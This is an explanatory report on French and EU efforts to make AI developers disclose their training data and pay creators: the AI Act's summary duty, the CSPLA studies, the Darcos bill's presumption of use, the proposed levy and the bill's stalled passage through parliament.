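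Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Companies that didn't sign the copyright chapter must still publish a summary of their training content, because the Act itself requires it.

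The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the large developers were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. They found four from smaller companies and public or collaborative projects, and a similar document for one of Microsoft's models. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models was the best, which suggests that the form was not too hard to complete.

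More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

The tracker has graded five Mistral summaries, giving each a C for both transparency and usefulness, and lists two of the company's Devstral models as missing summaries. The researchers count optional fields as if they were compulsory, so the grades do not measure legal compliance. But some of the gaps are in fields that the template requires.

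Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, a small model released in December 2025, leaves out several details. Mistral names one public data set, Common Crawl, but not the release, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. It confirms that it used crawlers but enters "NA" for their names, which website owners need to block them individually. The template requires a list of domains, but Mistral describes types of site, such as academic repositories and patent portals. Small firms must list domains too, so Mistral's size does not excuse this. Asked whether it has licensed content from rights holders, Mistral answers "Other" and refers to "data access agreements".

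Ministral 3 8B also builds on an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025, so Mistral does not yet have to summarise the older model's training data.

Another French company, Pleias, has earned the tracker's highest grades for both transparency and usefulness. It trains on public-domain and openly licensed texts, so it has less to lose by naming its sources. Pleias shows that a French developer can fill in the form properly, but Mistral might not be able to do so without exposing itself to claims or revealing a valuable source.

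### Is the AI Office enforcing the duty?

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

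Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many of the requests concerned copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, so it is not publicly known whether Mistral received one. The blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) suggests that the copyright requests went mainly to developers that had published no summary or had avoided informal talks with the AI Office. If so, developers that published a summary with little detail may face less pressure than those that published none.

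The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used a particular work. The task force had hoped that a complaint would lead the AI Office to make such a check and oblige the developer to prove that it had not used the work. A rights holder can still complain that a summary is incomplete, for example that Mistral's lacks the list of domains. If the AI Office ordered Mistral to supply the list, a newspaper with a large website could probably see whether Mistral had crawled it, but the novelist would still not know whether Mistral had used her book.

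## Should creators be paid through licences backed by a presumption of use, or through a levy?

French rights holders want AI developers to negotiate licences, and they support a bill that would make it easier to sue those who refuse. Mistral would rather pay a levy, a compulsory charge that goes into a fund for culture. In April 2024 the culture ministry commissioned, through the CSPLA, a legal and an economic study of payment, and both appeared in 2025.

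### What the two CSPLA reports proposed

*Rapport de mission sur la rémunération des contenus culturels* (Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, 2025) compares six ways to organise payment. The six differ mainly in whether an author can refuse the use of their work.

| Model | Can an author refuse? | Who settles the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Yes | The rights holder and the developer |
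| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by keeping the rights out of the collecting society | The society, for its members |
| Extended collective licence | Only by opting out | The society, for members and non-members |
| Compulsory collective management | No, only the society can refuse | The society |
| Statutory licence | No | The law, or a body it appoints |
| Exception with compensation | No | The law, or a body it appoints |

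The two lawyers chose the first model, with the second for rights holders who cannot or do not want to negotiate alone. They wanted to preserve consent because rights holders already feel dispossessed. They also noted that only the EU legislature has replaced the right to refuse with a right to payment, and only in exceptional situations. Prices could vary with the size of the developer and the type of use. Authors would normally receive a share of revenue, though a flat fee might be enough at first. Developers would also have to reach settlements for past use. Specialised intermediaries could spare developers thousands of separate negotiations by selling licences, and could supply the works as usable data.

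In the economic report, *Rémunération des contenus culturels utilisés par les systèmes d’IA*, Farchy and Blain (2025) put less weight on individual consent. Copyright law treats each work separately, but developers use works in bulk, so the economists looked for solutions that suit very large collections. They discuss direct deals and compulsory transfers, and suggest that the state could also help build a marketplace.

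The economists' main reason for payment is that AI output competes with human work. Translators' rates, for example, had fallen from about €21 to €17 or €18 per 1,500-character page. A translator can lose income this way even if no developer copied her translations. This argument supports a collective payment better than a licence, because a licence pays only the owners of the works that a developer wants. The economists also argue that developers have an interest in paying, because models deteriorate when trained on other models' output, so developers will need new human work.

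Either system has to divide the money. One method the economists describe is the Shapley value, which credits each source with its average contribution across all the orders in which a developer could add the sources. Suppose a model scores 6 with publisher A's books, 4 with publisher B's and 8 with both. A's books add 6 if they come first and 4 if they come second, so A's share is the average, 5. B's books add 4 or 2, so B's share is 3. With 20 publishers there are more than a million combinations, and an exact calculation would need a trained model for each. Contracts will probably use a cruder method, such as a percentage of the developer's revenue.

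### Few deals and failed talks

Some licences already exist, mostly in the press. OpenAI signed an agreement with Le Monde in March 2024, and Mistral signed one with AFP in January 2025. Maurel found almost none in other cultural sectors. News publishers can also sell a daily supply of new articles, which chatbots need to answer questions about current events. A novel does not change, so a developer that already has a copy has little reason to get another.

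In June 2025 the culture and economy ministries convened negotiations between developers and rights holders. The talks failed, which Maurel attributes to the unequal strength of the two sides. Meanwhile, senators Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias were finishing an inquiry into AI and creation, published in July. They thought the opposition between the two sides was unproductive, and warned that a weaker creative sector would eventually leave developers with less data (Darcos, Evren and colleagues, 2025, *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’exploitation des contenus culturels*).

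On 12 December 2025 the three senators and three colleagues introduced a bill based on a presumption of use, an idea from Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier. Five days later, rights holders from publishing, music, film, the visual arts and the press welcomed the bill in a joint statement, *En s’inspirant des travaux du ministère de la Culture, le Sénat propose* (2025).

### What the Darcos bill would change

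The bill's single article would add Article L. 331-4-1 to the intellectual property code. Under the version in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that a developer had used a protected work if a sign from the AI system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could then prove that it had not used the work.

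The senators amended their first draft on the advice of the Conseil d'État, which reviews bills. They replaced "exploited" with "used", because exploitation overlaps with the reproduction right, which only the EU can define. They limited the presumption to civil cases and extended it to companies that supply a model as well as those that build a product on one. They also applied it to pending lawsuits.

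Suppose a French novelist discovers that a chatbot can continue three paragraphs of her book almost word for word. If she sues the developer, she currently bears the burden of proof.

Under the bill, a writer would first present a sign that an AI developer had used her work. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) lists chatbot answers, expert reports, scientific articles, developers' own public admissions and facts from foreign lawsuits as possible signs. The judge would then decide whether the sign made use plausible. A chatbot answer containing three paragraphs of her work that appear nowhere else online would be good evidence, but one containing only a famous opening line would be poor evidence because hundreds of websites quote it.

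Maurel believes that output "in the style of" an author could be enough to trigger the presumption of use. Jean Bodart, a centrist deputy whose group supported the bill, objected that a model can learn a style indirectly. His objection is reasonable, since a model could learn to imitate a well-known novelist from reviews, extracts and other writers' imitations.

If the judge accepted the sign, the developer would have to show that it had not used the book. It could produce its records or ask for a court-appointed expert to search the training data under rules that protect trade secrets. Bodart doubted that a judge could tell whether a developer had handed over all its data. The same problem exists without the bill, and the novelist also has to prove use.

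If the developer fails to disprove use, the novelist has still not won the case. The Conseil d'État stresses that the bill creates a presumption of use, not of infringement, so the developer can still invoke the text and data mining exception. The court must then decide whether the exception applies. The novelist could lose if the developer found the novel on a site where the publisher had lawfully posted it without an opt-out.

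She would have a better chance if the developer got the book from a pirate library. A party that relies on an exception ordinarily has to show that it meets the conditions, so the developer might have to reveal where it obtained the book, which could be the presumption's most useful effect. But the presumption would not establish that the copying happened in France, so she would still have difficulty suing over a model trained in California.

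The presumption might also help in cases that rights holders have already brought. SNE, SGDL and the authors' union SNAC sued Meta in Paris in March 2025 over its use of books for training. If the bill became law before a final judgment, they could invoke the presumption. Rights holders had assured deputies that they were mainly concerned with American and Chinese companies, but an individual publisher could still sue the French company Mistral. During the Assembly committee's debate, the deputy Alexis Corbière said that the publisher Nouveau Monde Éditions had accused Mistral of using more than 200 of its books.

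### The objections to the presumption

Opponents argue that developers cannot prove they did not use a work. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, calls the required proof impossible. Developers told Maurel that they could not identify one item among billions. He replied that they chose their data and are responsible for keeping track of it. His reply is largely convincing for text, because software can search a stored data set for passages from a known novel. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the provenance of their data, though not work by work.

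The objection is stronger for older models. A developer may have deleted the data, or bought a collection without recording its contents. Better records will help with future models, but the bill would also apply to past training. Prisca Thevenot, a deputy from EPR, President Macron's party, proposed a six-month delay to let developers adapt. The delay would not have recovered lost records, and the committee rejected it.

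A second concern is that the bill would encourage lawsuits. Maurel answered that suing is expensive for rights holders and that the bill is meant to persuade developers to buy licences before a dispute begins. But developers will buy licences to avoid a lawsuit only if rights holders can afford to sue and have a fair chance of winning. The bill would therefore probably lead to more lawsuits at first, and publishers and collecting societies could use it more easily than individual novelists. Several deputies said that the prospect of the law had already revived negotiations. They supported the bill and gave few details, but their claim is consistent with how the presumption is supposed to work.

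Industry groups also warned that some models might be withdrawn from France, though they named none (Boero, 2026, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*). Maurel recalled similar warnings about Netflix when Europe proposed requiring streaming platforms to invest in local works, but Netflix stayed. The comparison is imperfect, since an investment quota is easier to budget for than an unknown number of lawsuits.

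A narrower dispute concerns how much evidence should trigger the presumption. *Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring a body of "concordant and serious" signs of use instead of a single sign. Maurel replied that this would make creators prove what the presumption was supposed to help them establish. Article 1382 of the civil code already lets judges infer facts from serious, precise and concordant evidence, so the amendment would have added little. But Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had themselves asked for "serious" signs, and the senators dropped that word. Restoring it would rule out weak claims based on style alone without requiring several pieces of evidence.

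### Does EU law leave room for a French presumption?

Éric Bothorel, another EPR deputy, tried to delete the article. His *Amendement N°AC4* (2026) relied on the national bar council's argument that EU law already harmonises the field. The Conseil d'État disagreed. Member states may set their own rules of evidence for enforcing EU rights, provided these do not make the rights excessively difficult to exercise, and the bill leaves the definition of infringement unchanged. SGDL's *Preuve d'utilisation des contenus culturels et informationnels par les IA* (2026) presented the Conseil's opinion as confirmation that the bill was sound. The opinion strongly supports the bill, but the EU Court of Justice would make the final ruling on any question of EU law.

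The European Parliament had backed a similar idea in a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, which Maurel quotes. The resolution called for a presumption of use where a developer does not provide full transparency, so a developer could avoid the presumption by disclosing everything. Under the Darcos bill, even a fully transparent developer would have to respond to a plausible sign of use, though it could do so easily if its records were complete.

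Several French amendments would have rewarded compliance with EU law in other ways. One of Bothorel's, published by the Assemblée nationale, would have protected developers from the presumption if they met their EU transparency duties. Midy (2026), in *Amendement N° 109*, asked only that judges consider compliance when assessing the developer's evidence. Both amendments have the same weakness, because a developer can fill in the Commission's template correctly without revealing whether it used a particular novel. Compliance is therefore no evidence that the developer didn't use the novel.

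*Amendement N° AC8* (Bothorel, 2026) would have limited the presumption to rights holders who had opted out. This has some logic, since many uses may be lawful under the exception when there is no opt-out. But it would also have excluded a novelist who had not opted out and whose book came from a pirate library, even though she does not need an opt-out to object to that use.

Maillard (2026), in *Amendement N° 26*, proposed a different incentive for developers, exempting them from the presumption if they had an agreement on text and data mining with organisations representing rights holders. This would encourage collective deals, but an author who belonged to none of those organisations could lose the presumption through a contract she had never accepted.

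### What a levy would offer instead

In March 2026, Arthur Mensch proposed a levy on AI developers' revenue. The money would go into a fund for culture, and developers would not need a separate licence for each work. In November he repeated that he opposed the Darcos bill and preferred a tax, citing technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an automated summary of an article on the news site Next.

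A levy avoids most of the problems described above. Nobody has to prove that a developer used a book, and as long as the charge applies to sales in Europe, a company pays no matter where it trained its model. American competitors would pay on the same basis as Mistral.

Under a 1% levy, a developer with €1 billion in European revenue would pay €10 million a year. In the American case over Anthropic's pirated books, the settlement was about $3,000 a book, or $1.5 billion in total. Ignoring exchange rates, €10 million would cover about 3,300 books at that price. The comparison is rough, because the settlement was a single payment for piracy and a levy would recur every year. AI companies would need €10 billion in revenue for a 1% levy to raise €100 million. That €100 million would be about 0.2% of the €47.1 billion that culture added to the French economy in 2022.

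The statutory licence that France Digitale proposed in 2023 would probably differ from a levy mainly in who receives the money. A statutory licence normally pays the owners of the works, even if their shares are only estimates. A levy paid into a cultural fund can finance new projects instead, so a novelist whose book a developer had used might receive nothing, while a film-maker whose work it had not used received a grant.

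Rights holders object to both schemes because under either they could no longer refuse or negotiate a price. Collecting societies told the Assembly's inquiry in January 2026, before Mensch made his proposal, that they wanted developers to ask permission and negotiate payment. Press publishers had also demanded prior permission a year earlier. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier rejected a statutory licence for similar reasons. France could tax developers' revenue, but it could not give them full legal protection in return, because EU law determines which exceptions to the reproduction right a member state may create.

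The case for a levy is stronger if the exception covers training, as Advocate General Szpunar believes. If a developer lawfully obtained the work of a novelist who had not opted out, she would then have nothing to license, and the presumption would only help her prove a legal use. A levy could still raise money for culture. If the exception does not apply, or the developer used pirated copies, rights holders would give up much more by accepting a levy in place of their claims.

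Parliament could adopt both. The socialist deputy Arthur Delaporte wanted large technology companies to pay a tax that would finance future works and to pay rights holders for existing ones. The two payments would serve different purposes, though developers would object to paying twice. A tax could address the competition that Farchy and Blain describe, including the competition faced by translators whose work no developer copied, and licences would pay for the works developers use.

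### How the Assembly ran out of time

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), published in the law journal La Semaine juridique, described the vote as political confirmation of the CSPLA report and the Conseil d'État's opinion. The Assembly's culture committee approved the text unchanged on 2 June. Maurel had insisted on this because the government had not put the bill on the fast track, so any amendment by deputies would send it back to the Senate. In that case, he saw little chance of final adoption before parliament stopped work for the 2027 presidential election.

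Support in the committee ranged from the radical left to the conservative right. EPR was divided, with Céline Calvez in favour and Thevenot and Bothorel against. The National Rally opposed the bill, although two years earlier one of its deputies had relayed SACD's criticism of the government. Its spokesman, Roger Chudeau, argued that France would defend its culture better by becoming a power in AI than by passing a purely French law.

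The bill was due to reach the full Assembly later in June, on a day reserved for the group that includes the Communists. Deputies filed more than a hundred amendments, and the debate did not take place. Satellifacts' *PPL IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that the bill returned to the agenda in late October, for the Socialist group's day on 19 November. Mistral and AFNUM continued to campaign against it, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026).

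Two days before the session, the bill slipped to seventh place on the agenda (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*). Its supporters were looking for a compromise that would allow a debate. The committee approved a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The supporters had therefore given up on passing the text unchanged, which Maurel considered the only quick route to a law.

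The compromise did not end the resistance. *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026), written on the day of the session, reports that EPR had already tried to slow the bill down and that the National Rally responded to the compromise with a series of sub-amendments. The socialists' day in the Assembly ended before deputies reached the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). The bill now needs another place on the Assembly's agenda and, if deputies adopt the compromise, a second vote in the Senate.
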